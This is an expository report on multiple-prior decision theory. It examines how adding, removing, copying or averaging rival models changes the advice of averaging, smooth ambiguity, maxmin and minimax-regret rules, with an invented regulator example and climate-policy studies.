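# Deciding which rival models or expert camps enter a multiple-prior set

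## What is a prior set, and how do decision rules use it?

A prior set is a collection of rival probability distributions that a decision maker keeps because the evidence does not settle which is right. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities a person holds before new data arrive. Most work on decisions with more than one prior has come from economists and statisticians. They have in mind a common situation in which a ministry or central bank has to act, its advisers disagree about how likely the bad outcomes are, and nobody can show that one adviser's probabilities deserve full trust. Several formal rules turn such a set into a choice of action. The choice can depend heavily on which distributions are in the set, and somebody has to decide that before applying any rule.

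### Why keep several distributions?

The standard theory of rational choice uses a single probability distribution. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a short list of consistency axioms behaves as if she assigned one probability to each event and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Someone who accepts the axioms can handle disagreement among advisers by taking a weighted average of their probabilities and using that as her own.

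Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that no single distribution can explain. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown mix. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when they bet on red, and also when they bet on black. These choices imply that they put the chance of red in the second urn below one half and the chance of black below one half, but the two chances must add up to one. Savage was among the people who chose against his own axioms and, after thinking it over, stuck to the choice.

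A set of distributions can explain this pattern. If the bettor considers every mix possible, from no red balls to 100, the expected payoff from betting on either colour ranges from $0 to $100 for the unknown urn but is exactly $50 for the known urn. A person who dislikes that range can choose the known urn both times. Ellsberg thought that such people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply, without actually expecting the worst.

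The case for prior sets can rest on the quality of the available probabilities instead of on urns. Heal and Millner (2015) argue this way in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, and see nothing irrational in following Savage's axioms in the urn problems. When an analyst averages several poorly tested models, expected utility theory treats the resulting distribution exactly like one from a single well-tested model, so the analyst's lack of confidence has no effect on the calculation. They contrast this with election polling, where Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight could combine many roughly independent polls into a forecast better than any one of them, because the polls' track records helped Silver choose the weights.

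There is much less evidence for ranking long-run climate models. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, reproduced twenty published distributions for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Almost all of them make values below 1°C very unlikely, and much of the disagreement is about the high end. Nobody can objectively measure how much the underlying models share data and features, and the experiment that would rank them properly can't be run because there is only one Earth. Equal weighting also lacks a compelling foundation, as DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) point out in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*. They add that nobody has shown that a good fit to past climate implies skill in predicting future climate.

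A decision maker who keeps the set has to give up at least one of Savage's axioms. In the best-known theories, it is the sure-thing principle, which requires a preference between two actions to depend only on the circumstances in which their outcomes differ. Another urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. If yellow also wins in both bets, the change affects the bets equally, so the principle requires the same preference. But most people switch, because exactly 60 balls are black or yellow, while anywhere from 30 to 90 are red or yellow.

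Heal and Millner concede that the principle is hard to fault taken alone, and that it is defensible to keep it and accept shaky probabilities for the sake of consistency. But they object to doing so everywhere. Where many plausible models make very different predictions and nobody can validate them, they think analysts who use a single distribution are pretending to have knowledge they lack. The dispute is therefore about whether consistency across choices matters more than candour about weak evidence, which the axioms alone do not determine.

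### Models, ambiguity and misspecification

Here, a model is anything that assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each available action. It can be a climate simulator, one expert's judgment, or the shared outlook of a camp of experts. In *Decision-making under model misspecification*, Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that a user of models faces. Risk is uncertainty within one model, where the user knows the probabilities but not the outcome, as in roulette. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in the set gives the right probabilities. Misspecification means that no model in the set is correct.

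The analyst partly decides how much of a problem to treat as risk and how much as ambiguity. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 climate-economy model structures from the published literature. It handles parameter uncertainty with an ordinary expected value but keeps the structures separate, on the grounds that there is no strong consensus about their probabilities. Another analyst could have kept the parameter values separate too, which would have produced a far larger set.

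Misspecification is harder to deal with because the correct model is, by definition, outside the set. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) proposes a cautious criterion for decision makers who posit a set of models but fear that none of them is correct. Under this criterion, they also consider distributions outside the set, but each carries a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest member. The original members therefore still matter a great deal. When Ghirri and colleagues apply the criterion to carbon budgets, decision makers with this fear adopt stricter budgets.

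### Four decision rules

Write *d* for an action, *m* for a model in the set, and EUₘ(*d*) for the expected utility of *d* if model *m* is right. The most familiar rule gives each model a weight μₘ, with the weights adding up to one, and selects the action with the highest value of

Σₘ μₘ EUₘ(*d*).

This amounts to merging the models into one distribution and maximising expected utility as Savage would. Disagreement between the models has no effect of its own, so an action worth 5 under every model ties with an action worth 0 under models that hold half the weight and 10 under the rest.

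The maxmin rule needs no weights. For each action the decision maker finds the model least favourable to that action, and then chooses the action whose result under its own least favourable model is best:

choose *d* to maximise minₘ EUₘ(*d*).

The least favourable model can differ from one action to the next. The rule still uses the probabilities inside each model, so it is less pessimistic than a rule that considers only the worst outcome any model allows. The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and in 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the version that uses sets of distributions. As Heal and Millner note, the rule leaves no room for judging one model in the set more plausible than another.

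Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that makes room for such judgments while still penalising disagreement. It brings back the weights, but passes each model's expected utility through an increasing function φ before adding up:

choose *d* to maximise Σₘ μₘ φ(EUₘ(*d*)).

If φ is a straight line, the result is the weighted average again. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as utility rises, a shortfall under one model lowers the total by more than an equal surplus under another raises it, so the rule penalises actions whose results vary widely across models. Ordinary expected utility represents dislike of risk in the same way, but with the curvature applied to outcomes instead of models. Klibanoff and colleagues stress that the set and the weights express what the decision maker believes, while the curvature of φ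 expresses how much she dislikes ambiguity. Maxmin is the limiting case in which that dislike is infinite. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the rule another axiomatic foundation and studied the special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true model.

Minimax regret, which Savage himself put forward for situations with little information, compares each action with what the decision maker could have achieved. Under each model she finds the best available action and subtracts the expected utility of the action under review. The difference is that action's regret under that model. She then chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest:

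choose *d* to minimise maxₘ [ maxₑ EUₘ(*e*) − EUₘ(*d*) ],

where *e* runs over all the available actions, *d* included. Like maxmin it uses no weights, and people sometimes confuse the two. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, explains that maximin, his term for the worst-case rule, looks only at the worst result an action may bring, while minimax regret looks at the worst result relative to what is achievable in the same circumstances.

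Maxmin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. Suppose one action costs 10 for certain, and another costs 0 under one model and 11 under a second. Maxmin selects the certain action because its worst-case cost is 10 rather than 11. Minimax regret selects the uncertain action because its largest regret is 1, while the certain action has a regret of 10 if the first model is right.

DeCanio and colleagues apply the regret rule to climate policy. Their set has 42 combinations, pairing six climate models with seven discount rates from 1 to 7 per cent a year. The discount rate is how quickly future costs lose weight in the calculation. They compute the best emissions path for each combination, add a policy of doing nothing, and evaluate the 43 policies under all 42 combinations. The rule leads to a discount rate of about 2 per cent and keeps warming below 2°C for most of the cost and damage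 settings they tried. They never say how probable any climate model is, but they do have to choose which six to include.

### A regulator with three models

From here on, this report compares the rules using an invented example. A regulator can restrict or permit an activity. Restricting it causes a loss of 10 with certainty. Permitting it has an expected loss of 2 under model A, 6 under model B and 8 under model C. Utility is minus the loss.

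| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the regulator permits | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Loss if the regulator restricts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Regret from permitting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret from restricting | 8 | 4 | 2 |

With equal weights, the expected loss from permitting is (2 + 6 + 8)/3, or 5.33. Maxmin uses the largest loss, which is 8 under model C. Both are below the loss of 10 from restricting, so the regulator permits under either rule. Minimax regret gives the same result, because permitting has the lower loss under every model and so causes no regret, while restricting could cause a regret of 8.

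The smooth rule needs a particular φ. A convenient choice, which Ghirri and colleagues also use, is the negative exponential, φ(*t*) = −exp(−*at*), where a larger *a* means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. Undoing φ after the averaging turns the score back into a loss: the certain loss that the regulator would find exactly as bad as permitting. With equal weights it is

(1/*a*) ln( mean of exp(*aL*) ),

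where *L* is the expected loss under each model. For *a* = 0.1 the three exponentials are 1.221, 1.822 and 2.226. Their mean is 1.756, the logarithm of that is 0.563, and dividing by 0.1 gives 5.63. Dislike of ambiguity has added only 0.3 to the plain average. At *a* = 1 the equivalent loss is 7.03, and as *a* grows further it approaches 8 without passing it.

| Rule | Permit | Restrict | Advice |
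|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights: expected loss | 5.33 | 10 | permit |
| Smooth ambiguity, *a* = 0.1: equivalent loss | 5.63 | 10 | permit |
| Maxmin: loss under the worst model | 8 | 10 | permit |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | 0 | 8 | permit |

Heal and Millner show that, when a policy can be adjusted by degrees, the smooth rule evaluates small adjustments as if the pessimistic models had more weight. In this example, with *a* = 0.1, the equal weights of one third would become 0.23 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.42 for C.

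The four rules agree because restricting is a dominated action, meaning that another action is at least as good under every model and better under some. Manski describes removing dominated actions as the first step of any decision under uncertainty, before choosing a rule. The economist Truman Bewley proposed ranking two actions only if their ranking is the same under every distribution in the set, and his approach would also lead the regulator to permit. No choice of weights or degree of ambiguity aversion could change the advice.

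All of this holds for A, B and C. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, observe that classical decision theory sorts states of the world into possible and impossible without explaining how the decision maker should do so. The regulator's list of models is similarly unexplained. Suppose researchers outside the regulator's usual circle ask it to consider a fourth model, under which permitting is far more dangerous than under the other three. What happens to the advice if the regulator adds this model to the set?

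## How much does the advice change when a model is added, removed or copied?

Suppose that permitting has an expected loss of 20 if the fourth model, D, is right. Restricting still has a loss of 10, so it is no longer dominated. With equal weights, the expected loss from permitting rises from 5.33 to 9, which is below 10, so a regulator who averages the models continues to permit. The other three rules switch to restricting. Under the smooth rule with *a* = 0.1, permitting is now as bad as a certain loss of 11.5. Under maxmin, its worst-case loss is 20. Under minimax regret, restricting is better by a smaller margin than under maxmin, because permitting has a regret of 10 if D is right, while the largest regret from restricting is 8, if A is right.

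A model is a decisive member of the set if removing it changes the recommended action. Only D is decisive under the smooth rule, maxmin and minimax regret. With equal weights D is not decisive but A is, because without A the average loss is (6 + 8 + 20)/3, or 11.3, and the regulator would restrict. So membership still matters under averaging, though the advice depends on a different member.

The rules also differ in how bad the fourth model has to be before it changes the advice:

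| Rule | The regulator restricts if the fourth model's loss from permitting is above |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | 10 |
| Smooth ambiguity, *a* = 0.1 | 17.2 |
| Minimax regret | 18 |
| Equal weights | 24 |

Maxmin has the lowest threshold because it favors restricting as soon as a single result is worse than the certain loss of 10. Minimax regret has a higher threshold because it also counts the large regret from restricting if A is right, so the optimistic models in the set still have some influence.

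These figures give D the same weight as the others. A regulator who doubts D could give it less and split the remainder equally between A, B and C. The smooth rule would then recommend restricting only if D's weight were above about 17 per cent, and the plain average only above about 32 per cent. Maxmin and minimax regret have no weights, so once D is in the set it counts in full, however little the regulator believes it, unless the regulator limits D's influence in some other way when building the set.

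### Copies and averages

Suppose two more research groups submit models, and both are copies of A. If every submission has equal weight, A's view now has half the weight. The smooth value of permitting falls from 11.5 to 9.2, so the regulator permits again, although nobody has learned anything new about the activity. One extra copy would lower the value only to 10.2, which is not enough to change the decision. If someone instead submits a second copy of D, the average loss rises to 11.2, and even the regulator who averages now restricts.

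Copying a model doesn't change the advice from maxmin or minimax regret, because repeating an entry in a list doesn't change its largest or smallest value. Copies don't affect the criterion that Ghirri and colleagues use for misspecification either, because its penalty depends on a distribution's distance from the nearest member of the set, which a copy doesn't change.

Copies affect the weighted rules only because the regulator counts submissions. If it gave the three copies of A a combined weight of one quarter, the smooth value would return to 11.5. But it would have to know they are copies, which is difficult with climate models that share some but not all of their code and data.

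Averages of existing models behave much like copies. A panel might propose a compromise model that is an equal mixture of B and D. Expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so permitting has an expected loss of 13 under the compromise, midway between the two models' losses of 6 and 20. An action's expected loss under a mixture is never higher than under the worst of its components, so adding the mixture can't change the maxmin advice.

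The argument for minimax regret needs one more step. Let model *m* mix *m*₁ and *m*₂ with weights λ and 1 − λ. Then

maxₑ EUₘ(*e*) ≤ λ maxₑ EUₘ₁(*e*) + (1 − λ) maxₑ EUₘ₂(*e*),

because on the left one action has to do well under both components, while on the right each component has its own best action. Subtracting EUₘ(*d*) from both sides shows that the regret of *d* under the mixture is at most the weighted average of its regrets under the components. In the example, permitting has a regret of 3 under the compromise model, against an average of 5 for B and D. A mixture therefore can't create a new largest regret.

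A result from finance has the same structure. De Vries and Toda (2026), in *Robust Asset-Liability Management*, study institutions, such as pension funds, that hold bonds to cover future payments and want protection against changes in interest rates. Their method chooses the portfolio that does best under the most harmful change in a specified set. They show that the problem is the same if the set instead contains every probability distribution over those changes, and that adding possible changes can't reduce the capital needed to absorb the worst one. Likewise, adding a model to the regulator's set can only worsen an action's worst case or leave it unchanged.

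Replacing models with their average has a different effect from adding the average to the set. Suppose the teams behind A and D agree on one joint model, which has half of the total weight and predicts a loss of 11 from permitting. The average loss from permitting over the whole set is still 9, but the smooth value falls from 11.5 to 9.2 because the disagreement between A and D is now inside one model, where the rule does not penalise it. Minimax regret also switches to permitting, which now has a largest regret of 1, compared with 4 for restricting. Only maxmin still restricts, because the largest loss is 11 from permitting and 10 from restricting. Experts who agree on a compromise before they report can therefore produce different advice from experts who report separately, even if the average of their views is the same.

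### Why the middle of the set can drop out

Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, considered policymakers who face a panel of experts with widely divergent beliefs. They suggested that this situation may be closer to pure uncertainty, in which the policymaker has no probabilities at all, than to the usual setting of expected utility. They relied on a 1972 theorem by economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, which shows that rational criteria under pure uncertainty depend on the extremes of what might happen rather than on the midpoint that analysts typically assume. Woodward and Bishop used such criteria to evaluate global warming policies in DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy.

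Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem bears on copying because one of its conditions is that merging two states of the world should not affect the choice if they give the same result for every action. Together with the other conditions, this implies that the choice can depend only on the best and worst result of each action. The merging condition is appealing because without it the advice depends on how finely an analyst divides up the possibilities. But accepting all the conditions means that experts in the middle of the range have no influence, whether there are ten of them or one.

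Minimax regret also ignores copies, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its ranking of two actions can change when a third becomes available, which Arrow and Hurwicz rule out. In applications, the result can still depend on very few members of the set. Slides from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, IAMC (2020), use twelve scenarios for climate damages, the highest of them fifteen times the reference case. The conventional regret calculation uses only the first and the twelfth. The top two scenarios are far above the other ten, and without them the upper end of the range would be a third as high. An analyst's decision to include those two therefore matters more than anything about the scenarios in between.

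Analysts sometimes set an endpoint for technical reasons. Economists have debated a discount rate of zero, but DeCanio and colleagues could not include it because their optimisation problem has no solution there, so they used 1 per cent as an approximation. In one setting, doing nothing about emissions costs 0.79 per cent of the present value of future world output at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and 42 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. Extending the set down to 0.5 per cent would bring still larger losses into the comparison, so their regret-based conclusion in favour of a rate of about 2 per cent may depend on the endpoint they chose.

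### Adding an optimistic model

Now suppose a fifth group offers model E, under which permitting the activity has a loss of −5 (a gain of 5) and restricting it still has a loss of 10. Maxmin continues to restrict, because the worst case for permitting is still a loss of 20 under D. Minimax regret also restricted when the set contained only A to D, but it now switches to permitting. If E is right, restricting leaves the regulator 15 worse off than permitting would, which is more than the regret of 10 from permitting if D is right.

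The smooth rule also switches, but only narrowly, with permitting now equivalent to a certain loss of 9.8. With this φ, a favourable outlier has a limited effect, since the equivalent loss could not fall below 9.3 however large a gain E predicted. An unfavourable outlier can raise the equivalent loss without limit. If D's loss were 100 instead of 20, the equivalent loss for A to D would be 86, while the average would be 29. So even with a moderate dislike of ambiguity, a single model with a bad enough forecast can have nearly as much influence as it would under maxmin.

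Maxmin can go against the camp most worried about the activity. Suppose E also implies that restricting would cause a loss of 25, perhaps because the activity would have prevented some greater harm. The worst-case loss is now 25 for restricting, under E, and 20 for permitting, under D, so maxmin permits. E is the most optimistic model about permitting and the most pessimistic about restricting, so its supporters are "the optimists" only about permitting. The same can happen in a real dispute when one camp fears the activity and another fears what will happen without it.

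In each cell of the table, the first number is for permitting and the second is for restricting. The rule selects the action with the lower number.

| Models in the set | Equal weights | Smooth, *a* = 0.1 | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5.3 v 10: permit | 5.6 v 10: permit | 8 v 10: permit | 0 v 8: permit |
| A to D | 9 v 10: permit | 11.5 v 10: restrict | 20 v 10: restrict | 10 v 8: restrict |
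| A to D, two extra copies of A | 6.7 v 10: permit | 9.2 v 10: permit | 20 v 10: restrict | 10 v 8: restrict |
| A to D, one extra copy of D | 11.2 v 10: restrict | 13.9 v 10: restrict | 20 v 10: restrict | 10 v 8: restrict |
| A to E | 6.2 v 10: permit | 9.8 v 10: permit | 20 v 10: restrict | 10 v 15: permit |
| A to E, restricting costs 25 under E | 6.2 v 13: permit | 9.8 v 15.3: permit | 20 v 25: permit | 10 v 30: permit |

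### Evidence from planning studies

The regulator's numbers are invented and make the advice easy to change. Water-planning researchers have studied how much it matters which models are in the set, using more detailed problems. They usually work with scenarios, and each scenario is a single possible future, equivalent to a model that puts all its probability on one outcome.

In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) used a standard hypothetical problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Reducing pollution costs money, but too much pollution pushes the lake past a threshold. Five inputs are deeply uncertain, including how quickly the lake removes pollution naturally. The researchers scored the same pollution plans on different sets of scenarios and compared the scores and rankings. The scores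 changed a lot but the rankings changed relatively little, so in this case a planner would make similar decisions whichever set was used.

That is only partly reassuring, because two rankings of a long list can agree closely and still disagree about which plan comes first. McPhail and colleagues also describe an earlier airport-planning experiment by Kwakkel and colleagues, in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand but worse when they covered a wide range.

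Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, found important differences between water plans optimised for robustness under different groups of climate scenarios. Their results may differ from the lake study's because McPhail and colleagues ranked plans from a fixed list, while optimisation can tailor a new plan to each group of scenarios. Policymakers who can adjust a policy by degrees face a choice closer to the optimisation case.

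### Climate deniers as a second model

The outlier in the regulator's problem was alarming, but van der Ploeg and Rezai (2017) examined a reassuring one in *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers*. They wrote after Donald Trump's election had brought people who deny human-caused global warming into the centre of American policymaking. They admitted the deniers' view as a second model of the climate instead of arguing against it. They then asked what an agnostic policymaker, who thinks either model could be right, should do about carbon emissions.

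Both models use the same economy, discounting and damages for a given amount of warming, all taken from a 2013 version of DICE. The science model also uses DICE's climate model. In the deniers' model, future industrial emissions don't enter the atmosphere, so warming peaks at 1.3°C whatever governments do.

At first, the policymaker can either charge the carbon price that would be best if the science model is right or charge nothing. The table shows the gain in welfare as a percentage of current world GDP, relative to the case where the science model is right and there is no carbon price.

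| | Price carbon | Don't price carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Science model is right | 17% | 0% |
| Deniers' model is right | 34% | 41% |
| Worst result | 17% | 0% |
| Largest regret | 7% | 17% |

Maxmin selects the carbon price with or without the deniers' model. Under either policy, the world is better off if emissions are harmless, so the deniers' model is never the worst case and does not affect the choice. Minimax regret does depend on the deniers' model, but it also selects the carbon price, because pricing carbon needlessly wastes 7 per cent of world GDP, while failing to price it when the scientists are right loses 17 per cent. A policymaker who maximises expected welfare should price carbon if the probability that the deniers are right is below about 70 per cent.

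This threshold depends on which science model the deniers' model is paired with. Van der Ploeg and Rezai repeated the exercise with damages that rise more steeply at high temperatures. The loss from wrongly doing nothing rose from 17 to 189 per cent of world GDP, while the loss from pricing carbon needlessly rose only from 7 to 12 per cent. The threshold is then 189/(189 + 12), or about 94 per cent.

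The weighted rule becomes more sensitive when the policymaker can choose any carbon price instead of all or nothing:

| Probability that the deniers are right | Carbon price in 2020, per tonne of CO₂ | Peak warming if the science model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $21.1 | 3.3°C |
| 10% | $19.1 | 3.5°C |
| 50% | $10.8 | 4.2°C |
| 100% | $0 | 7.0°C |

In the published version, van der Ploeg and Rezai (2019) describe the effect of a 10 per cent chance that the deniers are right as marginal, and report a similar proportional fall, from $91 to $84, when the policymaker gives future generations much more weight. "Marginal" is fair at 10 per cent, but without that extra weight on future generations the price falls by about $2 for every ten percentage points, and an evenly divided policymaker charges about half as much as one who trusts the scientists. Admitting the deniers therefore does not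 change the advice to have a carbon price, but the level of the price depends on how much weight they get.

Ambiguity aversion reduces their influence. Van der Ploeg and Rezai use a version of the smooth rule in which a coefficient η measures relative aversion to ambiguity, with zero giving expected welfare. If π is the probability that the deniers are right, and W_D and W_S are welfare under the deniers' and the science model, the policymaker acts as if that probability were

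π* = π / [π + (1 − π)(W_D / W_S)^η].

Welfare is higher under the deniers' model, so the ratio is above one and π* falls as η rises. With η = 800, a policymaker who thinks the deniers have a 50 per cent chance of being right acts as if it were about 20 per cent, and charges $17.1 instead of $10.8. As η grows without limit, the price approaches the scientists' price for any initial probability below one.

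A coefficient of 800 is less extreme than it looks, because total welfare in these calculations is very large compared with the differences between models. In one pair of results, welfare is 10,520 per cent of initial world GDP under the science model and 10,537 per cent under the deniers' model. The ratio is about 1.0016, which is only 3.6 when raised to the power of 800. This does not show that anyone is that averse to ambiguity. At low values of η the effect is small, so a policymaker with mild aversion stays close to the plain average and still has to choose a probability for the deniers' model.

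Van der Ploeg and Rezai also worked through a larger set that combines high or low economic growth, high or low damages, and either the science or the deniers' model. Removing the deniers' models from this set changes the policy chosen by minimax regret but not the one chosen by maxmin. Maxmin selects the carbon prices designed for low growth and high damages in both cases. Minimax regret selects that same policy when the deniers' models are included and the standard DICE policy when they are removed. The practical difference is modest. In the high-growth worlds, warming peaks at 3.5°C instead of 3.3°C if the science model is right.

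All these results assume that the science model is in the set. If an administration admits only the deniers' model, all four rules reduce to maximising expected welfare under that model and recommend a carbon price of zero. If the scientists turn out to be right, warming reaches 7°C and the world forgoes a gain worth 17 per cent of current GDP, or 189 per cent with the steeper damages. More ambiguity aversion would not help, because when π is one, π* is one for every value of η.

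Even the misspecification criterion that Ghirri and colleagues apply would fail here. It measures a distribution's distance from the set by relative entropy, which is infinite if the distribution gives a positive chance to something every member of the set treats as impossible. Van der Ploeg and Rezai define deniers as people who are completely certain that warming has only natural causes, so the criterion would always exclude the scientists' view.

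## Does decision theory say which models belong in the set?

An administration that admits only the climate deniers' model to its set breaks none of the axioms behind the maxmin rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler set out those axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that they published in a journal in 1989. They start with one person's preferences between actions and derive a set of models from them.

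Most of their conditions on the preferences are standard. The person can rank any two actions, her rankings are transitive, and small enough changes in the odds don't reverse a strict preference. If one action gives at least as good a result as another in every state of the world, she ranks it at least as high.

Two further conditions allow for a dislike of ambiguity. The first, certainty-independence, says that someone who prefers action *f* to action *g* keeps that preference after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an outcome that is certain. The usual independence axiom also covers mixtures with uncertain actions, but Gilboa and Schmeidler drop that part because mixing two uncertain actions can provide a hedge. With Ellsberg's unknown urn, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or on black gives an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. The second condition,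 uncertainty aversion, says that someone indifferent between two actions likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person meets these conditions exactly when some utility function *u* and some set *C* of distributions represent her choices, so that she ranks each action *f* by

min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*f*)].

The set *C* is closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The decision maker's preferences determine *C* uniquely unless she is indifferent between all actions.

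An observer could work out part of *C* from her bets. Suppose she finds a bet on either red or black from the unknown urn exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of the same prize. Then the chance of red ranges from 40 to 60 per cent across the distributions in *C*. But she knows nothing about the share of red balls in the urn. Another person with the same information might have a set running from 45 to 55 per cent, or from 0 to 100, and also satisfy every axiom.

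The theorem also holds in reverse. Anyone who applies the maxmin rule to a non-empty, closed, convex set satisfies the axioms, so the axioms don't exclude any such set, including one with a single member. They therefore don't help a public body construct its set. The body would need a complete ranking of its policies before anyone could derive the set, and with that ranking it would no longer need the set.

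Gilboa and Schmeidler mention two interpretations of *C*. It can describe a person's beliefs, as a single prior does in Bayesian theory, or it can list the possible distributions in a statistical problem, as in Wald's work. The second is closer to what a ministry needs, but then whoever formulated the problem supplies the list.

### Filtering by reliability

In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a procedure for building the set. As Weirich describes it in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, the decision maker lists every distribution that her information doesn't rule out and ranks them by reliability, which depends on the amount and quality of the supporting evidence. She then picks a threshold, drops the distributions below it, and applies the maxmin rule to the rest. The threshold reflects her attitude to what Gärdenfors and Sahlin call epistemic risk, the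 risk of excluding the correct distribution. If she accepts more of this risk, she sets a higher threshold and gets a smaller set.

Suppose the regulator gives A a 40 per cent chance of being correct, B 30, C 20 and D 10. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it keeps all four models, and maxmin restricts the activity because of D. With a threshold of 15 per cent, it drops D and permits the activity, accepting a 10 per cent chance that D was the correct model. With a threshold of 35 per cent, it keeps only A, and maxmin becomes ordinary expected utility.

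The procedure excludes models explicitly, which improves on an unexplained list. But D has no influence if it falls just below the threshold and full influence if it falls just above. As Weirich points out, the rule requires caution about bad outcomes but lets the decision maker choose how much epistemic risk to take. A regulator that wants to permit could therefore avoid most of the caution by setting a high threshold.

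The procedure also takes the initial list and the reliability ranking as given. Weirich notes that Gärdenfors and Sahlin never define reliability precisely, although they encourage readers to think of it as the likelihood that a distribution is the objectively correct one. Statisticians can define it more precisely when they have data on how well each model fits.

Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, objected that the ranking makes no sense if the distributions are degrees of belief. His example is Miss Julie, who is betting on a tennis match and can't decide whether the probability that player 1 wins is 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose one of these numbers is true and she gives each an even chance of being the true one. Her overall probability is then

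0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

She should bet with this number, although she had already excluded every value except 0.9 and 0.1. Any other weights strictly between zero and one lead to the same contradiction. If she refused to choose weights, she would not have the definite ranking by reliability that Gärdenfors and Sahlin need.

Levi avoids the problem by separating chances from degrees of belief. A chance is a property of a physical arrangement, such as a coin or two players on a given court. A claim about a chance is true or false, so someone who rejects it can be wrong. On Levi's view, a degree of belief is neither true nor false, only permissible or impermissible to use in calculating expected utility, and dropping a permissible one involves no risk of error.

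If Levi is right, a reliability threshold suits some models better than others. The regulator can ask how likely D is to be true if D is a claim about the activity's accident rate, but not if D is one expert's degree of belief. The regulator could still check how often the expert's past forecasts came true, but that would be evidence about the expert's skill, and excluding D on that basis would need a further argument.

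Levi also uses the set differently, allowing any action that has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible distribution. With A, B and C in the set, the only action allowed is permitting. Adding D means that restricting is allowed too, and the regulator has to decide between them on other grounds. So the advice still depends on which models are in the set, although adding a model can't make the rule forbid an action it previously allowed.

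Weirich prefers a similar rule from the statistician I. J. Good, and argues that it can accommodate a dislike of unreliable probabilities by counting exposure to risk as part of an action's outcome. Weirich's set contains every subjective distribution that fits the constraints the person places on her judgments, such as that an event's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. A public body would have to justify those constraints, which is much the same task as justifying the set.

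### Sets that come from someone else

Another approach connects the set to what a decision maker can defend to others. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* restates a 2010 result by Gilboa and colleagues that uses two preference relations. The first is objective, meaning that the decision maker could convince others of it, for example by arguing from scientific theories, and it can be incomplete. The second governs her choices and must be complete because she has to choose something.

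Two conditions connect the relations. Consistency requires her to follow the objective ranking wherever it exists. Caution requires her to choose a certain outcome over an uncertain action unless the action is objectively at least as good. Together with the more technical axioms, these conditions imply that the objective ranking is Bewley's, which requires every model in the set to agree, and that she chooses by maxmin over the same set.

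In the regulator's case, permitting is objectively better than restricting under A, B and C. Once D is in the set, the regulator can no longer make that claim, and caution leads it to restrict because the loss from restricting is certain. The theorem takes the set as given, but the idea behind it suggests a test of membership. A model belongs if, without it, the regulator would claim to have proved something that its audience could reasonably reject. This test is more useful to a public body than the original maxmin axioms, but somebody has to say who the audience is and what counts as reasonable. Van der Ploeg and Rezai's deniers, for example, would reject any proof that assumes the scientists' model.

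Another axiom in the same paper links membership to behaviour. Roughly, decision makers take a model seriously if they never choose an action over a certain outcome that would be strictly better if that model were correct. A regulator doesn't take D seriously if it permits when D predicts an expected loss of 20 and the alternative is a certain loss of 10. An outsider could use this axiom to check whether an agency acts on the models it claims to consider. But as with the original maxmin theorem, one can use it only to infer the set from choices, not to guide those choices.

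Economists have also given axioms for someone who receives a set of possible distributions from outside and then applies maxmin to a subset of it. This separates the information, which two officials may share, from their attitudes to its imprecision, which may differ. In one version the official shrinks the set towards a reference distribution. Suppose the reference is the equal-weight average of A to D, under which permitting has an expected loss of 9, and a number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the original spread remains. The worst-case loss is then

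(1 − θ) × 9 + θ × 20,

which is above 10 whenever θ is more than about 0.09. So the official would have to discard more than nine-tenths of the spread before D stopped being decisive. Shrinking can reduce the effect of a model in the original set, but it can't restore a model that the supplier left out.

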